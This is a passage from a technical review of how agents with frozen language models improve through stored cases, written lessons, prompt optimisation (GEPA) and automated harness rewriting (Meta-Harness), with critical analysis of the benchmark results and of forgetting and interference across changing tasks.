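If the network predicts a 0.9 probability of success, the loss is 0.11 when the agent succeeds and 2.30 when the agent fails. The network therefore changes most after confident mistakes.

Zhou and colleagues call this version "parametric memory", which can be confusing because the parameters belong to the small network, and training it never changes the language model. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (2025), a survey, points out that the language model receives only the text of the chosen cases, not the Q-values. A badly trained network could supply the planner with unhelpful cases, but it couldn't erase the planner's pretrained knowledge, such as its knowledge of Portuguese, and engineers could switch back to similarity search at any time.

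The records give the network a rather weak signal. When the planner reads four cases before a task, one success or failure doesn't show which of them mattered. The planner may also succeed on an easy question whichever cases it reads, and fail on a very hard one regardless. The network could predict success well just by recognising easy questions, but this wouldn't help it choose between cases for the same question.

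### The softmax rule

If the agent always picks the case with the highest Q, it may never discover that another case, with a low early estimate, is more useful. Memento's theory therefore rewards variety as well as success. It adds α times the entropy of μ to the objective, where entropy measures how evenly μ spreads its choices. The optimal retrieval policy is then a softmax:

μ*(c | s, M) = exp(Q(s, c)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s, c′)/α)

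The sum runs over all cases c′ in the bank. Suppose it holds three cases, with Q-values of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Case | Q | Chosen at α = 0.5 | Chosen at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 56% | 95% |
| Second | 0.6 | 31% | 5% |
| Third | 0.2 | 14% | 0.1% |

If the Q-values are accurate, the agent succeeds 71% of the time at α = 0.5 and 89% of the time at α = 0.1, compared with 90% if it always picks the first case. It succeeds less often because it sometimes picks the other cases to gather information about them.

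In a task with several retrievals, the value of choosing a case now also depends on the situation that follows. Under the softmax policy, the value of a situation, including the bonus for variety, is

V(s, M) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, c)/α)

In the example, this is 1.19 at α = 0.5 and 0.905 at α = 0.1. As α shrinks, the bonus disappears and the value approaches 0.9, the Q of the best case.

The learning update printed in *Memento* omits the division by α inside the exponential. Without it, the value at α = 0.1 would be 0.17, lower than the Q of even the worst case. Anyone implementing the multi-step method from the printed formula would need to restore the division. The omission doesn't affect the small network's loss, because Memento treats each retrieval as a single step and trains only on the immediate reward.

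Memento's learned retrieval also departs from the theory by taking the K cases with the highest Q-values instead of sampling from the softmax. Zhou and colleagues say this makes its decisions less random and easier to interpret. But it also removes the exploration that the softmax was meant to provide, so a useful case with a low initial Q-value may not be retrieved.

### Results on GAIA

GAIA is a benchmark of questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. Memento scored 87.88% on the validation questions, which put it at the top of the leaderboard in June 2025. It scored 79.40% on the 300 test questions, whose answers are not public.

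The validation score counts a question as solved if any of three attempts succeeded. With the same planner and executor, the agent solved 70.91% in a single attempt. Even an agent that learns nothing will usually solve more questions with more tries. Memento also started with an empty case bank and stored its attempts over the three rounds, so by the second round the bank could include its earlier attempt at the same question, marked as a success or failure.

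The number of attempts can change how systems rank. In Zhou and colleagues' table, Memento is just ahead of Alita, another agent, which scored 87.27%. But *MemScope* (2026) lists Alita at 75.15% for a single attempt, higher than Memento's 70.91%. Newer systems have passed both, and MemScope's own agent reached 83.64% in one attempt.

The test score is better evidence that cases transfer to new questions, because the agent used only cases from the validation set. Measuring how much the cases contributed would require comparing that score with the score of the same agent with an empty case bank.

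### The comparison with a trained agent

*Memento* also compares its agent with DeepResearcher, which learned to search the web through reinforcement learning that updated its weights. On seven sets of factual questions, Memento averaged an F1 score of 66.6 and DeepResearcher 51.8. F1 measures how closely the wording of an answer matches the reference answer.

This is weak evidence that memory works better than training, because the two agents use very different language models. DeepResearcher is based on Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights, while Memento uses GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. With no search, planner or memory, o4-mini scored 48.8, only three points below DeepResearcher, which was trained and could search the live web. On a second measure, in which GPT-4o-mini judges whether answers match in meaning, o4-mini alone scored slightly higher than DeepResearcher, 62.8 to 60.5.

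Memento scored 59.9 with a planner and tools but no cases, so it already had more than half of its 14.8-point lead over DeepResearcher without them. A fair comparison would use two copies of the same language model, giving one a case bank and training the other further.

### What the cases add

Zhou and colleagues' ablations, which tested the agent with parts removed, are better evidence for the value of memory. They used SimpleQA (short factual questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very difficult academic questions), and the seven datasets from the DeepResearcher comparison. In each cell, the first number is F1 and the second is the score from GPT-4o-mini.

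| Version of the agent | SimpleQA | Humanity's Last Exam | Seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executor alone | 19.7 / 21.5 | 6.4 / 8.7 | 48.8 / 62.8 |
| Executor with tools | 48.5 / 84.8 | 11.2 / 15.8 | 30.8 / 60.7 |
| Planner, executor and tools | 81.0 / 89.7 | 22.2 / 17.4 | 59.9 / 72.2 |
| Full agent with cases | 84.7 / 95.0 | 26.7 / 24.4 | 66.6 / 80.4 |

Adding cases raised every score, by 3.7 to 6.7 points on F1 and 5.3 to 8.2 points on the judged measure. Adding the planner raised F1 more, by 11.0 to 32.5 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, though, the planner raised the judged score by only 1.6 points, while the cases raised it by 7.0.

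Giving the executor tools lowered its scores on the seven datasets. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning the model had already seen the questions or answers in its training data. The judged score fell much less than F1, so part of the F1 drop may come from differently worded answers.

A case bank could raise scores by storing answers to the test questions. To check whether cases help with unfamiliar questions, the researchers filled the bank with attempts at four of the datasets and tested the agent on the other three. The gains ranged from 4.7 to 9.6 points. The smallest of the three datasets, Bamboogle, has 125 questions, so a gain of 9.6 points there is 12 questions.

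This is reasonable evidence of transfer from one style of factual question to another. We can infer little from it about more distant transfer, because the agent needs similar plans and the same tools for all seven datasets. The experiment also didn't test whether cases from web research would hurt the agent's performance on an unrelated job.

Retrieving more cases brought little further benefit. The table gives the averages for the seven datasets.

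| Cases retrieved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.9 |
| Judged score | 72.2 | 77.9 | 78.1 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 78.1 | 78.1 |

The first case provided 3.7 points of the 4.6-point gain in F1. Scores peaked at four cases and then fell slightly, but the differences are too small to show that extra cases hurt performance.

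One explanation for this pattern is that a single relevant precedent contains most of what the planner needs. Another is that any example of a good plan shows the planner the right format and level of detail. Applying the random-example control from *DS-Agent* to Memento would distinguish between these explanations. If a random case helped almost as much as a similar one, retrieving the right episode would explain little of Memento's gains.

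The best average in this table is also about two points below the 66.6 in the ablation, so small differences between retrieval settings are weak evidence that one setting is better.

### Learning over several rounds

Zhou and colleagues ran the agent on the seven datasets for five rounds to measure learning over time. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
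| No cases | 78.65 | 80.93 | 82.62 | 83.53 | 84.47 |
| Cases chosen by similarity | 79.84 | 81.87 | 83.09 | 84.03 | 84.85 |
| Cases chosen by the trained network | 80.46 | 82.84 | 84.10 | 84.85 | 85.44 |

The agent without cases improved by 5.8 points and each agent with cases by 5.0, so something other than the case bank drove most of the improvement. Zhou and colleagues present the rising scores as evidence of continual learning, but the scores may count every question an agent has solved in any round so far, in which case repeated attempts would raise them without any learning.

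The agents with cases scored higher in every round, but their lead shrank. With the trained network, it fell from 1.8 points in the first round to 1.0 in the fifth. If the agent were steadily learning from its growing case bank, the lead should have widened. The researchers attribute the flattening curves to the case bank soon filling up, since it is built from only about 3,000 questions and later rounds add little new.

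These results are also hard to reconcile with the ablation, where case memory raised the judged score on the same datasets by 8.2 points. The two experiments suggest that case memory helps this agent, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

### Whether learned retrieval is worth the trouble

In the same experiment, the trained network scored 0.6 to 1.0 points higher than similarity search in each round. One might expect such a small advantage if the network's training signal reflects the difficulty of a question more than the usefulness of a case.

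In *Memento-Skills*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) obtained a similar result with a later version of the system, which stores skills (folders of instructions and code) instead of plans. They trained a retriever on artificial requests, some that matched a skill and some that only sounded as if they did. On 140 such requests, its first choice was right 60% of the time, compared with 54% for a standard text encoder and 32% for keyword search. When the agent carried out whole tasks, it succeeded 80% of the time with the trained retriever, 79% with the standard encoder and 50% with keyword search. Matching by meaning instead of by keyword therefore improved task success much more than training the retriever did, which added only one point.

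A different team found a larger benefit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, adopt Memento's formula for the agent's behaviour but replace the network with a single number, Q, attached to each memory. After the agent uses a memory and receives reward r, the software updates the number:

Q_new = Q_old + η(r − Q_old)

With a learning rate η of 0.1, a memory's Q rises from 0.5 to 0.55 after a success, then falls to 0.495 if the next attempt fails. Q is in effect a running average of how well the agent does with that memory.

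To retrieve memories, the software first discards those that aren't similar enough to the new task. It then puts similarity and Q on the same scale and ranks the remaining memories by a weighted sum of the two. The first step prevents it from choosing a memory with a high Q from irrelevant tasks, which could happen if it ranked by Q alone.

Zhang and colleagues compared MemRL with MemP, an earlier memory system that doesn't learn such values. MemRL solved 3.8 percentage points more of the tasks at least once during learning, averaged over programming, household tasks in a text game, operating-system and database tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam. When the memories were then frozen, MemRL scored 2.8 points higher on new tasks. The gain was largest in the household game, at 5.8 points. Agents in that game explore and repeat similar routines, so MemRL has more chances to learn how useful each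 memory is.

A single Q value per memory can't distinguish between tasks, so if a case is excellent for late deliveries and harmful for cancellations, its value will settle at an average of the two. Memento's network can in principle give the same case a different value for each task, but it needs enough records to learn the difference.

Values of this kind predict success. In *MemQ* (2026), the Q-value of the top-ranked memory had a correlation of 0.64 with success across 480 attempts at automation tasks. This doesn't prove that high-valued memories caused the successes, because memories that an agent retrieves for easy tasks will get high values even if they contribute nothing. A stronger test would be to give the agent high-valued and low-valued memories for the same task and compare the results.

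### When more cases should help

*Memento 2* (Wang, 2025) gives a theory of when an agent with a frozen model can keep improving. In this theory, the agent's state includes both the situation and the case bank, because every action also changes what the agent can remember later. Storing a result corresponds to policy evaluation in reinforcement learning, and retrieving a better case to policy improvement.

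The theory limits how far the agent can fall short of the best possible policy:

shortfall ≤ [2R_max / (1 − γ)²] × (ε + δ)

R_max is the largest possible reward, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later rewards. The adaptation error, ε, is how badly the language model does when it adapts a stored case to a new situation. The retrieval error, δ, comes from choosing the wrong case. As the bank grows, new situations are closer to a stored case, so both errors should shrink.

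For a single step with a reward of 0 or 1, γ is 0 and the first factor is 2. If the errors add up to 0.05, the agent's success rate is at most 10 percentage points below the best possible. The guarantee is much weaker for long tasks. At γ = 0.9 the factor is 200, and the errors must total less than 0.1 for the formula to exclude any level of performance.

The theory assumes that similar situations have similar solutions. If the delivery company changes its refund policy, an old case may be almost identical to a new request and still lead the agent to the wrong answer.

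The experiments in *Memento-Skills* show how much the coverage of a memory matters. The agent practised on 100 GAIA questions, with up to three retries after a wrong answer, and rewrote its skills after failures. Its success rate on these questions rose from 65.1% on the first attempt to 91.6%, but it scored only 66.0% on 65 new GAIA questions. The researchers found that the agent never used most of its improved skills on the new questions, because they had too little in common with the old ones.

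Practice on Humanity's Last Exam transferred better. After working through 788 questions in eight subject areas, the agent scored 38.7% on 342 new ones. A version that could retrieve skills but not rewrite or add to them scored 17.9% on the same new questions and 52.3% on GAIA. According to the researchers, the agent often reused a skill from one biology question on another. A customer-service agent, which sees many similar requests, may therefore benefit more from stored cases than a general research assistant does.

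### Independent checks

Other researchers have built on Memento more than they have repeated its experiments, and neither MemRL nor *EvoArena* (2026) replicates the original results. MemRL borrows Memento's mathematics but uses a different memory and different benchmarks. *EvoArena* runs the Memento-Skills agent on 100 GAIA questions, but as a baseline for testing an additional memory method.

A broader comparison suggests that adding memory does not always help. *MemEvolve* (2025) tested seven earlier memory methods, not including Memento, in the same agent. On GAIA, the agent scored 69.09% without memory and between 66.06% and 69.70% with the seven methods. Only one method raised the score, by about one question. The paper's own method, which revises the design of the memory system itself, reached 73.33%.

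All seven did cut the agent's cost per task on GAIA, by roughly a fifth to a third. On xBench, a second set of search questions, two raised the agent's score compared with using no memory, one left it unchanged and four lowered it. On WebWalkerQA, which tests website navigation, six raised the score, by up to 2.4 points.

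## Stored lessons and self-written instructions

Memento's case bank stores past plans, and the language model must work out what they imply each time it reads them. An agent can also draw a conclusion once, write it down and reuse it. It might add the conclusion to a memory, rewrite its standing instructions or change its own code, all without changing the model's weights.

Three systems from 2023 introduced most of these ideas. In Reflexion, the agent attempts a task, receives feedback and writes a short criticism of what went wrong, which it reads before trying again. ExpeL collects successful and failed attempts at a set of training tasks, has a model compare them and write rules that apply to more than one task, and adds the rules to the prompt for new tasks. As Zhou and colleagues point out in *GDPevo*, Reflexion and ExpeL store text in a memory, whereas Voyager builds a library of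 executable skills. Voyager plays Minecraft by writing programs. When a program works, Voyager saves it with a description, and later programs can call it.

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three current methods on tasks that shift over time. The methods differ in how much of the harness they can change. ReasoningBank adds lessons to a memory, GEPA rewrites part of the prompt, and Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, memory, skills and control code.

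### ReasoningBank: lessons from every attempt

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that writes up to three lessons after each task. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and a short passage of advice.

When a new task arrives, the software converts the request into a vector and finds the past task with the highest cosine similarity. It copies that task's lessons into the system prompt and instructs the agent to consider at each step whether to use them. When the agent finishes, the same language model reads the record of the attempt and judges whether it succeeded, without seeing the correct answer. The model then writes down why the approach worked or, if it failed, the cause and how to avoid it. The software adds the new lessons to the memory without merging or deleting any.

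In one task in a simulated online shop, an agent had to find the date of a customer's first purchase. Without memory, it looked only at the list of recent orders and gave the date of the latest one. With ReasoningBank, a stored hint led it to the full order history, where it found the right date.

The researchers tested the method on 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark that uses simulated websites. They compared it with Synapse, which stores records of past attempts, and Agent Workflow Memory, which extracts common routines from them. All three memories used the same retrieval method. The table gives success rates in per cent.

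| What the memory holds | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.5 | 46.7 | 41.7 |
| Records (Synapse) | 42.1 | 47.7 | 42.6 |
| Routines (Agent Workflow Memory) | 44.1 | 47.6 | 40.8 |
| Lessons (ReasoningBank) | 48.8 | 53.9 | 46.3 |

ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 4.6 to 8.3 percentage points. The agent also needed fewer steps, so even with the tokens spent judging attempts and writing lessons, it used only about 4% more tokens than an agent with no memory.

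The model often misjudged its own attempts. On the shop tasks, its judgements were correct 72.7% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues found that the agent did about equally well with simulated judges of any accuracy between 70% and 90%. An agent may therefore be able to learn from its work without the reliable reward that reinforcement learning needs, at least on tasks like these.

Retrieving lessons from four past tasks helped the agent less than retrieving lessons from one. On the shop tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 39.0% of the time with no memory, 49.7% with lessons from one task, and 44.4% with lessons from four. The researchers suggest that extra lessons introduce conflicts or noise. Memento's scores hardly changed when it retrieved more cases, so the best number to retrieve seems to depend on the system.

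An agent can also draw lessons from several attempts at the same task. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overall success rate rose from 48.8% to 51.8% when the agent compared five attempts before writing its lessons.

### GEPA: testing new versions of the prompt

ReasoningBank stores a lesson without checking whether it helps. GEPA, which Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, introduced, tests each new instruction before keeping it. It starts with a simple prompt, a set of example tasks, a limit on the number of attempts, and a scoring function that also returns comments, such as a compiler's error messages. The software sets some of the tasks aside for comparing prompts and uses the rest as follows:

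1. It picks a prompt from the pool, which at first contains only the starting prompt, and runs the system on a small batch of tasks.
2. A language model reads the prompt, the records of the attempts, the scores and the comments. It works out which instructions helped or hurt, and writes a new version.
3. The software runs the new version on the same batch. If the average score rises, the new version joins the pool and the software tests it on the tasks it set aside.
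4. When the attempts run out, the software returns the prompt with the best average on those tasks.

If a system uses several prompts, for example one for searching and one for answering, GEPA revises them in turn.

The rule for picking a prompt in the first step keeps the search from settling on one approach too early. Suppose the software has set four tasks aside. Prompt A solves tasks 1, 2 and 3, prompt B solves only task 4, and prompt C solves tasks 1 and 2. GEPA ignores C, because A solves everything C does and more. It then picks A with a probability of three quarters and B with one quarter, in proportion to the number of tasks on which each has the top score. If it always picked the prompt with the best average, it would never build on whatever allowed B to solve task 4. On four benchmarks with Qwen3 8B, GEPA's rule gave an average gain of 12.4 points, and always picking the best prompt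 gave 6.1.

One of the systems in the study answers questions that need facts from more than one document. After the first search, a language model writes a second search query. The model's starting prompt was a single line naming its inputs and output. GEPA's version adds that the first search often covers only one part of the question, and instructs the model not to simply rephrase the question. It includes an example in which the first search finds the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, so the model should search for the region. With GPT-4.1 mini, the system's score rose from 38.0% to 69.0%.

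GEPA raised the average score across six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2 with GPT-4.1 mini and from 45.2 to 54.9 with Qwen3 8B. With Qwen3 8B, it also beat reinforcement learning on average. MIPROv2, an earlier method that chooses both instructions and worked examples, raised the same averages by 5.6 and 2.6 points. GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than MIPROv2's because they mostly contain instructions rather than complete examples.

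The instructions can also work with another model. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3 8B, used unchanged, raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9.0 points. Engineers can't transfer a weight update this way between models with different architectures.

An optional step combines the prompts of two candidates, for instance by taking the search prompt from one and the answering prompt from the other. This slightly increased the gain for GPT-4.1 mini but reduced it for Qwen3 8B. On an instruction-following test, Qwen3 8B's score fell to 28.2%, below the 36.9% it had with the starting prompt. Agrawal and colleagues think they may have used the step at the wrong time in the search for better prompts.

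Small changes to a prompt can do far more damage than this. The researchers also ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that lowered the score. It produced a prompt for competition mathematics that included irrelevant facts, for example that honey never spoils. GPT-5 mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10%, even though its weights, and so its knowledge of mathematics, hadn't changed. Accuracy fell because the model usually ended its reply with the placeholder from the formatting instructions instead of an answer.

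### Meta-Harness: editing the code around the model

A better prompt can't fix a harness that retrieves the wrong examples or leaves out something the model needs to know. Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Harness*, have a coding agent rewrite the harness itself. The aim is to find the harness H* that gets the highest average score from a frozen model:

H* = argmax over H of the average of r(τ, x)

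Here x is a task, τ (tau) is the trajectory that the model produces on it with harness H, and r is the score.

The coding agent is Claude Code with Opus 4.6. It starts with a folder containing several harnesses, their scores and the full records of their attempts. It searches these files for the causes of failures and writes one or more new harnesses, each a Python program. The software checks that each program works with the rest of the system, runs it on a set of search tasks, and saves the code, scores and records in the folder. The cycle then repeats. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses in a few hours.

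Harnesses that score badly stay in the folder because the coding agent can learn from them. At the end, the researchers choose a harness by its score on the search tasks. Chen, Huang and colleagues used a stricter version for an agent that keeps working while its harness changes. Their version accepts an edit only if it improves accuracy on validation tasks.

A run on 89 difficult command-line tasks shows how the coding agent uses the folder. Its first two harnesses each fixed a plausible bug, but both scored well below the starting harness's 64.4%. The agent noticed that both also had a new prompt telling the model to clean up after itself, and concluded that the model was deleting files it still needed. It restored the old prompt, and the next harness scored only 1.1 points below the starting one. Three more changes to the prompt or control code also lowered the score. The seventh harness,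 the best of the run, left the existing code alone and added a command that lists the available files, programming languages and other tools before the model starts work.

With Opus 4.6 as the frozen model, the final harness solved 76.4% of the 89 tasks, compared with 74.7% for the hand-written harness it was based on, a difference of only one or two tasks. The search used the same tasks as the final test.

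The text-classification experiments used separate test data. The frozen model, GPT-OSS-120B, had to predict criminal charges from case descriptions, diseases from symptoms, and the ingredients of chemical reactions from their products. The best harness averaged 48.6%, 7.7 points higher than ACE, a leading hand-designed system that builds up written advice. The harness also added less than a quarter as much text to the prompt as ACE did. Most of the gain came from criminal charges, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. On chemical reactions, the harness scored two points lower than ACE.

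The winning program lists all the possible categories, then shows one relevant example of each, followed by pairs of similar examples that belong to different categories. A person can read this strategy in the code and reuse it. In a separate experiment on olympiad mathematics, one harness that looks up solved problems improved all five models tested by an average of 4.7 points, although the search that found it had used only one of them.

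### Rewriting strategies and goals

In *GEPA* and *Meta-Harness*, the tasks and scoring are fixed, and the agent looks for better ways to do the tasks. Games make it easier to see how a strategy changes. *Agents of Change* (Belle, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) used Settlers of Catan, a board game in which players collect resources, build settlements and cities, and win by reaching ten points. The opponent was a conventional program that searches two moves ahead.

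In one version, an "evolver" agent read the results of past games, searched the web and rewrote the prompt of a second agent, which played the game. It did this ten times, testing each prompt in five games on a small map. The second agent then played ten games on the full map with the best prompt. The table gives the average number of points.

| Player's instructions | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 | Mistral Large |
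|---|---|---|---|
| Game state only | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Prompt written by people | 3.8 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| Prompt rewritten by the agent | 4.4 | 7.2 | 3.7 |

Claude 3.7 wrote detailed short- and long-term plans covering where to settle, which resources to collect and how to respond to the opponent. Mistral Large mostly reacted to the previous games and made few changes. Claude's player almost doubled its score but won only one of its ten games. With so few games and so much dice luck, the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance.

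A second version wrote the playing program itself, starting from a blank template. Separate agents analysed the games, researched the rules, suggested strategies and wrote the code. The size of the benefit is unclear, because Belle and colleagues report two different scores for Claude's best program, 2.8 points in the main results and 6.1 in an appendix. A player that moves at random scores 2.3.

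The Catan agents could change their strategies, but their goal was always to win. In *Self-Evolving Software Agents*, Robol and Giorgini (2026) built a prototype that generates its own goals. It uses the belief-desire-intention model, an older design for software agents. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true of its surroundings, desires are the goals it could pursue, and intentions are the goals it has committed to. The agent repeatedly updates its beliefs, selects an intention and carries out a plan.

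Designers usually supplied the goals for earlier agents of this kind, but this prototype began with none. It received a written description of a simulated world, inspired by the delivery game Deliveroo.js, and a few functions for acting in it. A separate module monitored the agent's experience. When the agent perceived something it could not interpret or use, the module had a language model generate new goals, revise the agent's reasoning and write code for new actions. The agent tried these out and kept only the ones that worked.

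The prototype found workable goals and wrote code that achieved them, but it had trouble carrying successful behaviour over from one version of the agent to the next. Robol and Giorgini list this "behavioural inheritance" among its main limitations. The prototype also became less robust as its world grew more complex. Their three-page paper gives no figures and doesn't identify which behaviours were lost, so the prototype is evidence that an agent can generate goals this way, but not that it can build on them reliably. The researchers suggest better memory and stricter selection of new behaviours as remedies.

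### Self-written skills on business tasks

*GDPevo* measures how well agents write instructions for office work. It has 240 tasks in 24 groups, covering areas such as finance, healthcare and law. Each group has five training tasks and five test tasks set in the same simulated company. The company has its own rules, such as which customers to exclude from a mailing, and a model can't know them in advance. Each training task reveals some of the rules, and the test tasks combine them in new ways.

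The agent works through the training tasks and writes what it learned in a skill file. A fresh copy of the agent then reads the file and attempts the test tasks. During training, Zhou and colleagues gave the agent either the questions alone, the questions and the scores of its own attempts over three rounds, or the questions and their correct answers. The table gives average scores in per cent.

| Model | No skill | Questions only | Scores of own attempts | Correct answers |
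|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 49.4 | 55.8 | 57.8 | 64.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 59.3 | 67.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 46.1 | 51.0 | 55.5 | 60.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Preview | 43.6 | 46.2 | 47.2 | 48.8 |

Skills raised the average score in every case, by 2.6 to 16.4 points. Even without answers or scores, the agents could learn to navigate the company's databases. But the best result is still far below the 91.6% that a non-expert achieved with GPT-5.5 and access to the training tasks' answers, notes and grading rules.

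Zhou and colleagues' benchmark favours these gains because their software kept a group of tasks only if a test agent, also using GPT-5.5, improved by about 10 to 30 points after studying the correct answers. A skill file would probably help less on a job with fewer hidden rules to learn.

The method for writing the skill made little difference. A single sentence asking the agent to summarise its experience raised GPT-5.5's score by 15.5 points, while four more elaborate skill-writing tools raised it by 11.1 to 13.0. The choice of model mattered more. DeepSeek gained only about five points with any of the five methods.

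### What cases and lessons leave out

Suppose the food-delivery agent has cancelled the wrong order for a customer who had two. A full record of the conversation includes the customer's words, both orders, each action and the result. The agent might reduce this record to the lesson "ask before cancelling an order". The lesson is short and easy to apply, but it omits the fact that the customer had more than one order. An agent that followed it would ask every customer to confirm a cancellation, even those with only one order.

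In the *GDPevo* tasks on court administration, DeepSeek's model studied the correct answers and turned patterns in them into general rules in a skill file. Several answers omitted certain fees, so the file included a rule never to charge them. Some deadlines were about 30 days apart, so 30 days became the default. With the file, the agent scored 73.9% on the training tasks. On the test tasks, it scored 39.8% with the file and 48.4% without it. The rules held for the training cases, but the correct fees and deadlines depend on the court, the date and the status of the case. Full records would have kept these details, although the agent would still have had to notice that they mattered.

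Records are long and full of incidental detail, and the model has to work out the lesson every time it reads one. In the ReasoningBank experiments, using only successful attempts, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 40.6% of the shop tasks with Synapse's records and 46.5% with lessons. Adding failed attempts raised these figures to 41.7% and 49.7%. Unlike a record of a failed attempt, a lesson can include which step was the mistake and what to do instead.

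Lee and colleagues found the opposite when the reader was a coding agent trying to improve a harness. Given the earlier harnesses' code and scores, the agent produced harnesses with a median accuracy of 34.6% on the text-sorting tasks. Adding written summaries of the attempts raised the median only to 34.9%, while giving the agent the full records raised it to 50.0%.

The difference probably comes from how each agent uses the text. An agent in the middle of a task needs brief advice that fits in its prompt. A coding agent looking for the cause of a failure can search a large folder for one revealing line, which a summary may have left out because its writer didn't know it would matter.

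An agent can keep each task's original record along with the lessons drawn from it. ReasoningBank does this, but puts only the lessons into the prompt. If a lesson turns out to be too broad, engineers or a later model can use the record to find the missing condition and rewrite the lesson.

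## How memories and instructions interfere and go out of date

An agent with frozen weights keeps what its model learned in pretraining, but it can still lose what it learns later. It stores those later lessons as text, and a new lesson may replace an old one, appear in tasks where it doesn't apply, or stay in use after the facts have changed. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that an external memory moves the conflict between stability and plasticity into retrieval and prompt construction rather than removing it.

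### Three methods on changing tasks

In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen and colleagues gave an agent several kinds of task in turn and kept testing it on all of them. The agent used Gemini 3.6 Flash with frozen weights and learned through GEPA, ReasoningBank or Meta-Harness. It practised on 50 tasks of one kind, then 50 of the next. Nobody told it when the kind of task changed, and after each task it learned only whether it had succeeded. The researchers used four sequences:

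- **Topic:** questions about three databases, covering Formula 1 racing, an online coding community and thrombosis patients.
- **Workflow:** requests that leave out a necessary detail, then complete requests that use the same tools.
- **Domain:** simulated science experiments, then complete tool-use requests, then the Formula 1 database.
- **Compound:** the coding and Formula 1 databases, then incomplete requests, then complete ones.

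After every 50 tasks, the researchers tested the agent on separate tasks of every kind in the sequence, with eight attempts at each. Let A(t, k) be its accuracy on kind k after t practice tasks, and Bₖ its accuracy before any practice. Practice on kind k ends at τₖ, and the whole sequence ends at T. Three quantities then describe what happens to each kind of task:

Plasticity: Pₖ = A(τₖ, k) − Bₖ

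Interference: Iₖ = average of max(0, Bₖ − A(t, k)) over the tests before practice on kind k begins

Forgetting: Fₖ = max(0, A(τₖ, k) − A(T, k))

Plasticity is the gain from practice. Interference is the harm that earlier lessons do to a kind of task the agent hasn't practised yet. Forgetting is the harm that later lessons do to a kind it has already practised. The stability score is minus the sum of average interference and average forgetting, so the best possible score is zero. The table gives averages over the four sequences, in percentage points.

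| Method | Plasticity | Stability | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA | +6.2 | −4.3 | +3.7 |
| ReasoningBank | +3.3 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| Meta-Harness | +2.2 | −2.1 | +1.4 |

On average, all three methods left the agent more accurate than when it started, except on the topic sequence, where GEPA finished 1.7 points and Meta-Harness 1.5 points below the starting accuracy.

GEPA learned the most and also lost the most. Chen and colleagues attribute this to where each method stores its lessons. GEPA rewrites a single strategy text that the agent reads in every task, so each change affects all tasks. ReasoningBank gives the agent a lesson only when a new task resembles the one the lesson came from.

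Meta-Harness also edits shared files, but in the topic and workflow sequences at least half of its proposed edits failed the validation test. This kept it stable but limited what it learned. When it had to accept the best available edit every time, its stability score fell from −0.3 to −3.1 on the topic sequence and from −0.5 to −5.5 on the workflow sequence.

Small differences in these results may be noise, because the unmodified agent's accuracy on the same test tasks varied by about two points from one sequence to another. The stability score also exaggerates losses slightly, because it counts chance falls in accuracy but not chance rises. The larger effects are more convincing, particularly where the agent's behaviour changed along with its score.

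### Learning to ask, then unlearning it

The clearest case comes from the workflow sequence with GEPA. At first, when a request lacked a necessary detail, the agent nearly always guessed and called a tool, asking the user only about 5% of the time.

The agent first practiced on 50 incomplete requests, and GEPA rewrote its instructions to discourage guessing. On incomplete requests, the agent then asked questions 29.8% of the time, and its accuracy was 15.5 points higher than at the start. The next 50 requests were complete, and unnecessary questions counted against the agent. GEPA then rewrote the instructions to have the agent call tools without asking. After that, the agent asked questions on incomplete requests only 11.2% of the time, and its accuracy on them had fallen to 2.5 points above the start.

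Forgetting on incomplete requests was therefore 15.5 − 2.5 = 13.0 points. Accuracy on complete requests rose by 6.5 points, with no interference beforehand. For the whole sequence, plasticity was (15.5 + 6.5) / 2 = 11.0 and stability was −(13.0 + 0) / 2 = −6.5.

Meta-Harness similarly reversed its instructions in the compound sequence. During practice on incomplete requests, it wrote a rule against guessing into its prompt, memory and skill files, and the agent began asking 60.8% of the time. Halfway through practice on complete requests, it overwrote all three files with instructions to call tools immediately. The agent then asked on only 8.5% of incomplete requests, and its accuracy fell by 10.2 points.

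A rule to ask for any missing required detail, and otherwise act, would have worked for both kinds of request. GEPA probably didn't write this rule because none of the requests in the second half of the sequence rewarded asking. The food-delivery agent could lose its lesson about ambiguous cancellations in the same way if, for a few weeks, every customer happened to give an order number.

### Competition for space in the prompt

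Lessons can displace one another even when they don't conflict. Chen and colleagues traced each line of GEPA's strategy text to the tasks that had prompted it. In the topic sequence, the text after the first 50 tasks was entirely about the Formula 1 database, and accuracy on that database was 7.5 points above its starting level. After practice on the second database, the Formula 1 lines made up 75% of the text and the gain was down to 3.5 points. After the third database, they made up 40%, and Formula 1 accuracy was 2.0 points below its starting level.

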